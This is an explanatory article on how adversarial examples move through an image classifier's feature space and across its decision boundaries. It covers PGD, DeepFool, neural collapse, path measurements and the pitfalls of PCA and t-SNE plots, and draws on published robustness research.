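# How adversarial examples move through a neural network's feature space and across its decision boundaries

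## What does crossing a decision boundary mean inside a network?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model gives the wrong answer for it. In the usual case, someone shifts each pixel of a photograph by a carefully chosen amount too small to see. A neural network that classified the original correctly then puts the altered photograph in another class, often with high confidence.

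Adversarial attacks are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies them as "evasion" attacks, which target a trained model in use without interfering with its training. NIST traces these attacks back to 1988 and describes how researchers fooled the linear classifiers in spam filters in 2004. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who found the same weakness in deep image networks in 2013, coined the name "adversarial examples". Defence remains hard, and NIST notes that stronger attacks later broke many published defences.

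Robustness tests usually record only whether a network's final answer is right. Before it answers, the network converts the picture into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and an adversarial change too faint to see in the picture moves that vector a long way. Researchers have tracked the direction of this movement, whether it increases or decreases the vector's magnitude, and where it ends. Following their work requires knowing what a network computes in its last two steps.

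### A feature map and a linear layer

Take a network that sorts images into C classes. All its layers except the last turn an image x into a vector φ(x), the feature vector, and together these layers form the feature map. The last layer is linear. For each class i it holds a weight vector wᵢ and usually one extra number bᵢ, the bias, and it computes a score

zᵢ = wᵢ · φ(x) + bᵢ

where the dot is the inner product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up). This score is the logit of class i. The class with the largest logit is the network's answer.

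A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum, so that

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C)).

People read the largest of these probabilities as the network's confidence. The exponential preserves order, so softmax cannot change which class scores highest. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, normally cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

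The feature vector is usually much shorter than the input. For example, an image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers, which the common network ResNet18 reduces to 512.

### How an attacker builds an adversarial example

An attacker adds a small perturbation δ to the image. Its size, measured by a chosen norm, may not exceed the perturbation budget ε. Under the L∞ norm, or max norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the L2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation may not exceed ε, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest hardly change.

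In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) motivated the max norm by the limited precision of digital images. Many images store each pixel value in 8 bits and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not react to smaller differences. Budgets in current use are somewhat larger, usually 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

Goodfellow and colleagues also introduced an attack that needs very little computation. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss, then shifts every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises it. In their demonstration on GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the predicted class.

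One large step assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way, and it does not. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established it as a standard attack. In the L∞ version the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ]

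Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y the true label, L the loss and α the step size. The projection Π moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. In the L2 version, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation when its length exceeds the limit. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used typical settings for CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and ten steps.

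That rule describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class y′, replaces y with it and changes the plus sign to a minus, so that each step lowers the loss for y′. Both forms need gradients, so they belong to the white-box setting, where the attacker knows the network completely. Both refer only to the loss and the pixels and don't specify a path for the feature vector, so any regularity in that path is a by-product.

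PGD often starts from a random point within the budget instead of the clean image. To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. For each image, the final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers, but the perturbations were far apart, with angles between them close to 90°. So one image has many adversarial examples of about equal strength, and any path traced through feature space shows only one run of the attack.

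The same authors built a defence around the attack. Standard training minimises the average loss on clean images, while adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss each image can produce within the perturbation budget. In practice, this means running PGD on the training images during training and fitting the network to the perturbed versions. The resulting network is much more accurate under attack but less accurate on clean images. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, report that a standard network scored 96.2% on clean CIFAR-10 test images and 2.6% under PGD, while its adversarially trained counterpart scored 87.3% and 55.2%.

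### One boundary, curved in the input and flat in the features

The decision boundary between two classes is the set of points where their scores are equal and no third class scores higher. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) describes an adversarial example geometrically, as a point close to the original but on the other side of that boundary. This description works in both image space and feature space, but the boundary has a very different shape in each.

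A network's decision boundary is curved in input space. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) traces the boundary of randomly weighted networks from the last layer, where it is a flat hyperplane, back to the input, where some of its curvatures grow exponentially with the network's depth. Random networks are only a baseline, though. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied two small networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured the boundary's curvature at the point nearest to each of 1,000 images. It was close to zero in the large majority of directions and substantial in a few.

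Those few strongly curved directions matter for attacks. Fawzi and colleagues collected 200 of them that different images share. For one of the networks, the part of an adversarial perturbation lying within these directions had 0.64 of the perturbation's total length, compared with 0.25 for random noise.

The boundary is more complicated farther from the images. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) plots the network's output along straight lines between pairs of images. Most lines cross the boundary once, but some cross it several times, and this happens more often between test images than between training images. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) shows that the boundary in input space consists of flat pieces if the network is built from ReLUs, common units that pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a boundary bends where the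 pieces meet instead of curving smoothly.

In feature space none of this remains. Classes i and j tie when zᵢ = zⱼ, and writing out the two logits gives

(wᵢ − wⱼ) · φ + (bᵢ − bⱼ) = 0.

This is a linear equation in φ, so its solutions form a hyperplane, however deep the network and however it was trained. Any curvature of the boundary in input space comes from the feature map. The hyperplane is perpendicular to wᵢ − wⱼ, and Roth and colleagues point out that an attack can therefore change the difference between the two classes' scores only by moving the features along that direction. Moving them at right angles to it leaves that difference unchanged, though it may give a third class the highest score.

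Because the boundary is flat in feature space, the distance to it from φ is the margin (the gap between the two logits) divided by the length of wᵢ − wⱼ. Finding the distance to the boundary in input space would require a search. *USAD* (2026), a method for detecting adversarial examples, uses the distance from a feature vector to the nearest decision boundary in feature space.

An attacker may be unable to cover even a short distance in feature space, because the attacker changes pixels directly and the feature map determines which feature vectors the allowed changes can produce.

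### Length and angle

Leave out the biases for a moment. An inner product equals the two lengths times the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so each logit splits into three factors:

zᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ · ‖φ‖ · cos θᵢ

The first is the length of the class's weight vector, the second is the length of the feature vector (the feature norm), and θᵢ is the angle between the two vectors. The feature norm is the same in every logit, so multiplying φ by a positive number multiplies all logits by that number. Their order stays the same, but the gaps between them, which determine the confidence, widen or narrow. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, compare the feature norm to a temperature, a number by which engineers divide all logits to make a network's confidence more or less extreme.

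Suppose there are two classes with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an image has the feature vector φ = (3, 1). The logits are 3 and 1, so the network predicts class 1 with a margin of 2 and a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. Halving the feature vector to (1.5, 0.5) reduces the margin to 1. The network still predicts class 1, but with a probability of about 0.73.

| Feature vector | Norm | Margin | Confidence | Class without bias | Class if class 2 has a bias of 1.5 |
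|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 2) | 6.32 | 4 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 1) | 3.16 | 2 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 1.58 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 2 |
| (0.3, 0.1) | 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 1 | 2 |

The norm, margin and confidence are those without a bias. The boundary here is the diagonal line where both entries are equal. Shrinking the vector from (3, 1) to (1.5, 0.5) reduces its distance to the boundary from 1.41 to 0.71. But shrinking it straight towards the origin never takes it across, because the boundary passes through the origin. To cross, the vector must turn from its starting angle of 18° from the weight vector of class 1 to more than 45°.

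A feature vector can cross the boundary at any length. The nearest boundary point to (3, 1) is (2, 2), which is slightly closer to the origin, but (4, 4) is also on the boundary and is much farther out. The geometry of the last layer therefore doesn't determine whether features shrink as they cross, and only measurements on real attacks can show whether they do.

A bias can shift the boundary away from the origin, so that changing a vector's length alone changes its predicted class. If class 2 has a bias of 1.5, the logits for (3, 1) are 3 and 2.5, and the network predicts class 1. Halving the vector to (1.5, 0.5) gives logits of 1.5 and 2, so the prediction changes to class 2, although the vector's direction is the same. The switch happens when the vector has shrunk to three quarters of its original length. At the origin, the network always predicts the class with the largest bias.

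How much this matters depends on the size of the biases. Pearce and colleagues found that, in the final layers of trained networks across several architectures and datasets, biases tend to be small and weight vectors have similar lengths. In such a network, the predicted class is, to a good approximation, the one whose weight vector makes the smallest angle with φ. The approximation is worst when φ is very short, because even a small bias can then exceed the differences between the weight vectors' dot products with φ.

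### Class means and neural collapse

Researchers usually describe a feature vector's movement relative to the class means. The mean μᵢ of class i is the average feature vector of its clean examples. In a network that has trained for long enough, these means settle into a very regular pattern.

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks, covering three architectures and seven image datasets, and kept training after the networks had stopped making errors on their training images. They named the result neural collapse and defined it by four tendencies:

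- The features of each class gather at its class mean, so that the spread within a class goes to zero.
- The class means, once one subtracts the average over all classes, approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as C such vectors can be. This arrangement is a regular simplex.
- The weight vectors line up with these centred means.
- The network's answer becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

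The cosine between any two centred class means tends to −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. With two classes, the cosine is −1 and the means point in opposite directions. With three, it is −1/2, an angle of 120°. With ten, it is −1/9, an angle of about 96°, and with a thousand, the angle is just over 90°.

Under neural collapse, if the weights line up with the centred class means, wᵢ − wⱼ points along the line from μⱼ to μᵢ, and the boundary cuts that line at its midpoint. The simplex cosine holds only for centred vectors. In many networks, the features come out of ReLUs and cannot be negative, so any two feature vectors are at most 90° apart when measured from the origin. Papers can therefore report different lengths and angles for the same network, depending on whether they centre the features.

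Neural collapse describes training images, and its simplex is only an idealised picture of test images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the collapse fails to occur on test images, including for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and Su and colleagues found the same. Pearce and colleagues found that the weight vectors of similar classes, such as dog breeds, point in more similar directions than they would in a simplex. Small adversarial perturbations also move features from one class's cluster towards another's.

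### Four movements that share a name

Papers use "trajectory" for at least four kinds of movement, and a finding about one need not hold for another.

Papyan and colleagues tracked movement over training epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The image stays fixed while the network's weights change, which also changes the feature vector, the class means and the boundary. To plot the features of attacked images over training, Su and colleagues had to compute a new attack against the network at each epoch.

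Movement through layers means following one input from the first layer to the last, with the image and the weights fixed. Each layer has its own space, often with a different number of dimensions, so lengths at different depths can't be compared directly. The flat boundary exists only in the space of features that feed the last layer. Su and colleagues also compared layers to find the depth at which attacked images stop clustering the way clean ones do.

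Along an attack trajectory, the image changes while the network stays fixed. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) defines the trajectory as the sequence of images x₀, x₁, …, x_T that PGD produces in T steps. The feature map φ turns these images into a path in feature space, φ(x₀), φ(x₁), …, φ(x_T). When the attack starts from a random point, as Durgule's does, the first move away from the clean image is partly noise.

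A ray trajectory also changes the image, but it needs only the finished perturbation Δx. Roth and colleagues scale that perturbation up from zero and record φ(x + tΔx) as t increases, reaching the adversarial example at t = 1. The image changes along a straight line, though its features may follow a curve. The ray and the attack trajectory can share both end points and still cross the boundary in different places, because PGD never produced most of the images along the ray.

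## How is the path of an adversarial example measured?

To measure a path, a researcher attacks an image, computes its feature vector at several points along the way, and compares those vectors with the original image's. Finding a baseline for judging the movement is harder than recording the vectors, because any change to the pixels moves the features.

### Recording the path

The researcher first discards every image the network already misclassifies. Such an image starts on the wrong side of the boundary, so there is no crossing to record, and an untargeted attack may push it deeper into the wrong class. For this reason, Durgule kept 3,000 correctly classified test images per network.

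The filter makes networks harder to compare, because each one classifies different images correctly. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, instead ran the same 1,000 handwritten digits through all 48 networks, but their standard networks had a clean accuracy of 0.89, so about one digit in ten was misclassified before any attack. Keeping only the images that every network classifies correctly would avoid both problems.

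A researcher records an attack trajectory by computing the features after every PGD step. Durgule used 20 steps, each a quarter of the perturbation budget. Each trajectory began from a single random start, because choosing the most damaging of several runs would favour unusual paths. To measure accuracy under attack, Durgule instead used several random starts and kept the worst result for each image.

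For a ray trajectory, the researcher computes the features at chosen fractions t of the finished perturbation Δx, and can space these fractions as finely as needed near the boundary. An attack trajectory has points only at the inputs PGD produced at each step.

### Random noise of the same size

If an attack moves the features by 5 units, that distance is hard to interpret without knowing how far random noise as large as the adversarial perturbation would move them. Roth and colleagues therefore measured every image twice, once along the perturbation and once along the noise.

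Random noise can obey the same L∞ limit as an attack but have a smaller Euclidean length. An attack that changes every pixel value by the full +ε or −ε has a length of ε√d for an image of d values. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε has a typical length of only ε√(d/3), or 58% of that. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the lengths are 1.74 and 1.00. With this noise as the control, some of the attack's apparent effect would come from its greater length. Roth and colleagues set the expected norm of the noise approximately equal to that of the perturbation. Another option is to change each pixel value by +ε or −ε at random, which matches both the L∞ and Euclidean norms.

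Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation rarely changes the network's answer. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that noise in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to reach the decision boundary, where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55. The proof covers linear classifiers and nonlinear ones whose boundary curves little enough, and their experiments on deep networks agreed with it.

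The noise control therefore gives a baseline for how far features move, but it seldom produces a boundary crossing to compare with the attack's. The same paper suggests a way to produce one, which is to let the attacker search only within a random subspace of m dimensions. The perturbation length needed to cross the boundary then falls to about √(d/m) times the minimum. If m is 1% of d, that is ten times the minimum, so a partly random perturbation can cross the boundary while still being fairly small.

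### Displacement, length, angle and alignment

Write x′ for the attacked image, i for its true class, j for the wrong class that the attack moves it towards, and Δφ for φ(x′) − φ(x). Four measures describe the move:

- **Displacement** is the distance the features travel, ‖Δφ‖.
- **Norm ratio** is the new feature norm divided by the old one, ‖φ(x′)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖. A value below 1 means that the vector has become shorter.
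- **Angle** is how far the vector has turned, arccos[ φ(x) · φ(x′) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(x′)‖) ].
- **Alignment** is the cosine between the move and the weight-difference direction, Δφ · (wⱼ − wᵢ) / (‖Δφ‖ ‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖).

In the earlier two-class network, with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), an image of class 1 has features (3, 1). An attack moves the features to the boundary point (2, 2), so Δφ is (−1, 1) and the displacement is √2, or 1.41. The norm falls from √10 to √8, a ratio of 0.89. The inner product of the two feature vectors is 8, which gives a cosine of 0.894 and an angle of 26.6°. The weight-difference vector, (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), equals Δφ, so the alignment is 1.

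Other attacks could reach the same boundary elsewhere:

| End point | Displacement | Norm ratio | Angle | Alignment | Change in logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 1.41 | 0.89 | 26.6° | 1.00 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2.00 | 0.45 | 26.6° | 0.71 | 2 |
| (4, 4) | 3.16 | 1.79 | 26.6° | 0.45 | 2 |

The angle is the same in all three cases, although the vector shrinks by more than half in one and nearly doubles in another.

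The last column is the inner product Δφ · (wⱼ − wᵢ), without division by the lengths. It equals the change in the gap between the two logits, and Roth and colleagues report it as alignment. It depends on both the distance and the direction of the move, so a short move straight toward the boundary can change the gap as much as a longer, less direct one. Roth and colleagues found that attacks have much larger alignment than noise, but part of the difference comes from the attacks' larger displacement.

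Noise has no target class, so for the noise baseline Roth and colleagues took the largest alignment with any weight-difference vector, which biases the baseline upward. For the cosine version, chance level is roughly 1/√512, or 0.04, the typical size of the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in 512 dimensions. Even a cosine of 0.3 would be far above chance.

### Locating the crossing

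On a ray, the logit crossover point is the value of t at which the two scores are equal:

zⱼ(x + tΔx) = zᵢ(x + tΔx)

The crossover is the point on the line from the original input to the adversarial example where two classes have equal scores. A researcher can find it by bisection, which means checking the midpoint, keeping the half in which the order of the scores changes, and repeating. A crossover of 0.4 means that 40% of the perturbation was enough to make the two scores equal. If the line crosses the boundary several times, bisection finds only one of the crossings. A third class may have the highest score at the crossover, in which case the network's answer had already changed before it.

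The corresponding measure for an attack trajectory is steps to failure, the first PGD step after which the network gives a wrong answer. Durgule counts from zero, so a failure at step 0 means the first update caused the error. Halving the step size roughly doubles the number of steps. An image that the network never misclassifies during the attack has no failure step, so averaging over only the failures would make a robust network look weaker than it is.

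In feature space, the distance to the nearest boundary follows directly from the logits and weights, but in input space, finding it requires a search. The usual method is DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), an attack designed to find the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer.

DeepFool replaces every logit with its linear approximation at the current image, which makes all the boundaries flat. The distance to the boundary with class k is then

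|zₖ − zᵢ| / ‖∇zₖ − ∇zᵢ‖

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The algorithm takes the class with the smallest distance, moves straight to that boundary, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the predicted class changes. The steps often converge to a point on the boundary without passing it, so the method multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02.

In the two-class example, applying the same rule to the features takes only one step because the scores are linear in the features. The gap is 2, the gradient difference is (−1, 1), and its squared length is 2. The step is therefore (2/2) × (−1, 1), which moves the point from (3, 1) to (2, 2). The extra 2% moves it to (1.98, 2.02), just inside class 2. Roth and colleagues added a binary search to DeepFool so that the final point lies precisely on the boundary.

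DeepFool is greedy, so it isn't guaranteed to find the shortest path across the decision boundary. Like any attack, it gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, as Burfitt and colleagues point out. The bound seems fairly tight. On a CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's average perturbation was 2.3% of the image's norm, compared with 2.4% for the optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, while the other method took more than 50.

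Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack gave 12%, so a researcher who relied on it would place the boundary about five times too far away. Part of that gap arises because the comparison used Euclidean length, whereas the one-step attack works within the max norm.

The boundary that DeepFool finds is also not necessarily the one the attack crossed. An adversarial example that moved from cat to dog may now be closest to the boundary between dog and deer.

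### Neighbours and whole distributions

Nearest-neighbour recovery measures whether an attacked image stays close to its clean version in feature space, relative to other images. The recovery rate is the share of attacked images whose clean version is among the k clean feature vectors closest to them. Ismalej and colleagues used k = 10 with 1,000 images, so random placement would give a rate of 1%. The rate depends on the number of images, because a larger set has more clean images that could be closer to the attacked image than its own clean version.

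Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the clean features and the attacked features as two clouds of points. It uses a kernel, a function k(u, v) that is large for similar vectors and small for distant ones, and combines three averages:

MMD² = mean k(clean, clean) + mean k(attacked, attacked) − 2 · mean k(clean, attacked)

If the clouds coincide, points are as similar across the two clouds as within each, and the result is zero. Ismalej and colleagues used the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖u − v‖²), with γ set to one over the squared median distance between points. To test whether an MMD value was larger than expected by chance, they shuffled the labels "clean" and "attacked" 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that gave an MMD at least as large as the original.

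MMD compares clean and attacked images as two groups, without matching each attacked image to its clean original. If an attack moved every cat into the dog cluster and every dog into the cat cluster, the two groups could look identical in feature space and MMD would be near zero, even though the network would misclassify every image. Measuring displacement and recovery would reveal the swap.

Some researchers had reported that the MMD test could not distinguish adversarial images from clean ones. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, traced this failure to the Gaussian kernel, which treats all regions of the data alike and so needs many samples to find a local difference. They found that a kernel built on a trained network's features worked much better. They also warned that the shuffling test assumes independent samples and raises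 too many false alarms when they are not independent, for instance when an attacker makes several adversarial images from one photograph.

Matched pairs cause the opposite error when every attacked image has its clean version in the other set, because shuffling splits up the pairs and makes the shuffled sets differ more than the real ones. This effect appears in some of Ismalej and colleagues' p-values. At the smallest budget, one network had a p-value of 1.000 for all three random seeds, whereas independent samples from one distribution would give values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A high p-value in this design is therefore weak evidence that the attack left the features unchanged.

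### Scale and origin

Raw distances from two networks are not comparable. Multiplying every feature of a network by ten and dividing the last layer's weights by ten, with the biases unchanged, leaves the logits, predictions and adversarial examples the same but makes every displacement ten times as large. In *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019) likewise note that larger weights in the next layer can magnify any difference in a hidden unit's activation.

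Ismalej and colleagues correct for this by dividing the mean displacement by the median distance between pairs of clean images in the same network. For one of their adversarially trained networks, a displacement of 3.36 and a median distance of 23.1 gave a normalised displacement of 0.145. With ten equally common classes, about nine in ten pairs contain images from different classes, so the median mostly reflects how far apart the classes are. A network whose classes are closer together will therefore have a higher normalised displacement for the same movement.

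Norm ratios, angles and cosines stay the same when all features are rescaled by the same factor, but can change when the factors differ. In the two-class example, suppose we double the first feature and halve the weight that multiplies it. A ReLU network allows this because doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output. The move from (3, 1) to (2, 2) becomes a move from (6, 1) to (4, 2), with the same logits. The norm ratio drops from 0.89 to 0.74, the angle from 26.6° to 17.1°, and the alignment from 1 to 0.8. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different feature geometry. This rescaling does not affect the change in the logit gap, the crossover point or the distance to the boundary in input space.

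The origin matters too. Many papers subtract the global mean, the average of all clean features, before measuring anything. Suppose the two class means in the example are (3, 1) and (1, 3), so that the global mean is (2, 2). An image moves from its class mean to the boundary at (2, 2) and on to the other class mean:

| Point on the path | Norm from the origin | Norm from the global mean | Angle turned, from the origin | Angle turned, from the global mean |
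|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3.16 | 1.41 | 0° | 0° |
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 0 | 26.6° | undefined |
| (1, 3) | 3.16 | 1.41 | 53.1° | 180° |

How the feature vector changes at the boundary depends on the point it is measured from. It shortens by a tenth and then recovers when measured from the origin, but it shrinks to zero and then reverses direction when measured from the global mean. A claim that features "collapse" at the boundary therefore needs a stated reference point. Displacement and alignment are the same in both cases because they depend only on the difference between two feature vectors.

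### Layer, attack and step size

Displacement, angle and recovery can be measured at any layer, but the weight-difference direction is defined only in the space that feeds the last layer. In an earlier layer, the closest equivalent is the gradient of the logit gap with respect to that layer's activations, which changes from point to point.

Different attacks also stop in different places. DeepFool stops as soon as the predicted class changes, so its end point lies just past the boundary. PGD keeps raising the loss for a fixed number of steps, which can take the features well into the wrong class. The feature norm at the end of PGD may therefore differ from the norm at the boundary. In untargeted attacks, the leading wrong class can change along the way. Researchers usually compute alignment for the class the network finally predicts, so the early part of the path can look poorly aligned if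 it was heading toward a different wrong class.

A fair comparison of paths would match the size of the perturbations actually applied, because attacks with the same nominal budget can change an input by different amounts. Ismalej and colleagues ran two attacks with the same nominal ε of 8/255. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues changed the digits by an average Euclidean length of 0.67, while a second attack, labelled L∞, changed them by only 0.16. The second attack divides the gradient by its largest entry, so only the pixel with the steepest gradient moves by the full ε.

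The step size determines how finely the path is recorded. With steps of a quarter of the budget, a pixel can travel from one limit to the other in eight steps, and a network without adversarial training may misclassify the image after the first. The recorded path then has no points between the starting image and the first misclassified one, so it misses any dip in the feature norm at the boundary. Smaller steps help, as does bisecting between the last correctly classified image and the first misclassified one. Some quantities hardly depend on these settings. For example, the detection rate of Roth and colleagues' method was nearly constant between 10 and 1,000 PGD steps.

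### Pictures in two dimensions

Most readers see these paths in plots, which leave out nearly all of the dimensions. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of adversarial robustness, shows how much a plot depends on which dimensions it keeps. It plots flat slices through the input space around a single image. The boundary is strongly curved in some slices and straight in another. In a slice along two random directions, the boundary is far from the image, so the plot gives no sign that an adversarial example exists nearby.

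Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the features onto the directions in which they vary most. The projection is linear, so a straight path stays straight. Distances can shrink but never grow. A PCA plot does not show a crossing when the direction that separates two classes has little variance. Suppose clean images differ widely in their first two features and only slightly in the third, which decides between two classes. PCA keeps the first two. An attack that changes only the third can move an example across the boundary without moving its point in the plot.

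PCA can also make a random path look structured. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) showed in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that, for a long random walk in very many dimensions, the first component captures about 60% of the variance and the first two about 80%, and the plotted walk follows a smooth curve. They were studying how network weights move during training, but the mathematics applies to other random walks with many more dimensions than steps. Finding 80% of an attack trajectory's variance in a plane is therefore no evidence of a simple path if PCA was fitted to that trajectory alone. Fitting PCA to the clean features and then projecting the path onto those components avoids the problem.

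*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) introduced a method that projects features onto the plane through the tips of the classifier's weight vectors for three chosen classes. *MaxSup* (2025) uses the same method for classes that a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, often confuses. This plane is useful for studying attacks because it contains all the weight-difference directions among the three classes. The gaps between their logits therefore depend only on a point's position in the plot, and the boundary between any two of them is an exact straight line. An example's path crosses one of these lines in the plot exactly when it crosses the corresponding boundary in feature space, though a fourth class may have the highest score.

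t-SNE, probably the most familiar of these methods, has no fixed rule that assigns a feature vector a place on the page. It arranges all the points together so that close neighbours in feature space stay close in the plot. The distances between clusters then mean little. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, tested what this does to a moving point. They made a t-SNE plot of two overlapping clusters, froze it, and moved one extra point evenly from the centre of one cluster to the centre of the other. Between 47% and 48% of the way, the plotted point jumped from one cluster to the other.

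An attack that moves features steadily would look like a leap across empty space in such a plot. A point drawn well inside a cluster may also lie between classes in the actual feature space. Liu and colleagues found this when they fed photographs of textures to a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. Some textures appeared inside the compact clusters for deer, trucks and cars, although their feature vectors resembled those of both CIFAR-10 images and other textures. Colouring each point by the class the network predicts from the full feature vector at least shows which side of the boundary it lies on.

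Gigante and colleagues introduced M-PHATE for data that change over time, and used it to follow hidden units through training. It builds a graph that links similar points at the same moment and links each point to itself at different moments, then lays the graph out so that points connected by many short routes end up close together. In their test, M-PHATE preserved only 26% of each unit's ten nearest neighbours within a moment, though this was clearly better than the 6% preserved by ordinary t-SNE.

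Ismalej and colleagues adapted M-PHATE to images, linking each clean digit to its attacked version, and measured mainly in the resulting three-dimensional layout. They also report the same measures in the original 64-dimensional feature space. For standard networks under the one-step attack at a budget of 16/255, the recovery rate was 0.87 in the original features and 0.25 in the layout. Most of the apparent loss of neighbours came from the projection, so path measurements should use the full feature vectors.

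## In which direction do the features move towards the boundary?

To change the predicted class, an attack has to push the features along the weight-difference direction. Roth and colleagues gave the fullest analysis of this in 2019. They derived the best move for an attacker who could edit the feature vector directly, explained why attacks on pixels approximate it, and measured what real attacks do. They also used their findings to build a detector, but later work defeated it. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have changed part of the account of what surrounds an adversarial example.

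### The shortest way across

Suppose an attacker could edit the features directly. Any change Δφ splits into a part along the weight-difference direction and a part v at right angles to it:

Δφ = α(wⱼ − wᵢ) + v

Only the first part changes the gap between the logits of classes i and j, which is also called the log-odds because it equals the logarithm of pⱼ/pᵢ. The part v only makes the move longer, so the optimal move leaves it out and is a multiple of wⱼ − wᵢ. This argument applies whenever dropping v keeps the move within the attacker's limit, as it does for a limit on Euclidean length.

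In the two-class example, the moves from (3, 1) to (2, 2), (1, 1) and (4, 4) all have α = 1. They differ only in v, which is zero for the first, (−1, −1) for the second and (2, 2) for the third.

Roth and colleagues also proved that the alignment of a successful attack cannot be negative. Before the attack, the true class scores at least as high as class j, and afterwards it scores no higher, so the gap must have shifted towards j. Because the definition of success guarantees some movement in this direction, only the amount is informative.

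### How a change in pixels becomes a change in features

Real attackers change the features indirectly, by changing pixels. A small pixel change δ moves the features by about Jδ, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of rates at which each feature changes with each pixel value. An attacker who wanted a particular feature change could try to invert J to find δ, but this tends to be numerically unstable.

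Engineers have the same problem with robot arms. They know how the hand should move and need to find the joint angles that will move it. One solution, the Jacobian-transpose method, is to multiply the desired movement by Jᵀ (J with its rows and columns swapped), take a small step in the resulting direction, and repeat. Roth and colleagues showed that a small enough step brings the features closer to the goal if the movement it produces, JJᵀΔφ, points at least partly towards that goal.

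Gradient attacks do nearly the same thing. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is Jᵀ times its gradient with respect to the features. For a targeted attack on class j, the feature gradient is

∇L = p₁w₁ + … + p_C w_C − wⱼ

While the network still gives the true class i a probability pᵢ close to 1, the expression is close to wᵢ − wⱼ. Lowering the loss then shifts the pixels along Jᵀ(wⱼ − wᵢ), which is the Jacobian-transpose step for moving the features along wⱼ − wᵢ. An untargeted attack instead uses the sum of the weight-difference vectors towards all the wrong classes, each weighted by that class's current probability. The second most probable class usually has the most influence.

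The features don't move exactly towards the goal, though. A pixel step along Jᵀ(wⱼ − wᵢ) moves the features along JJᵀ(wⱼ − wᵢ), which gives more weight to the features that respond most strongly to the pixels. Suppose the two-class network has two pixels, each controlling one feature, and the first feature is twice as sensitive as the second. The goal is (−1, 1), but the pixels move along (−2, 1) and the features along (−4, 1), which is 31° off the goal. Starting from (3, 1), the features reach the boundary at (1.4, 1.4). If the second feature is twice as sensitive instead, they move along (−1, 4) and reach the boundary at (2.6, 2.6). Both paths close the logit gap, but the first shortens the feature vector and the second lengthens it.

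The L∞ version of PGD bends the path further because it keeps only the sign of each entry of the pixel gradient. The theory therefore predicts steady progress towards the boundary but does not predict the sideways movement.

### A nearly constant rate

Roth and colleagues found that, along a ray trajectory, the features move in the weight-difference direction at a nearly constant rate over the relevant range, so the logit gap closes almost in proportion to the size of the perturbation. A deep network could have produced a much less regular curve, and Roth and colleagues left open which properties of the architecture cause this regularity.

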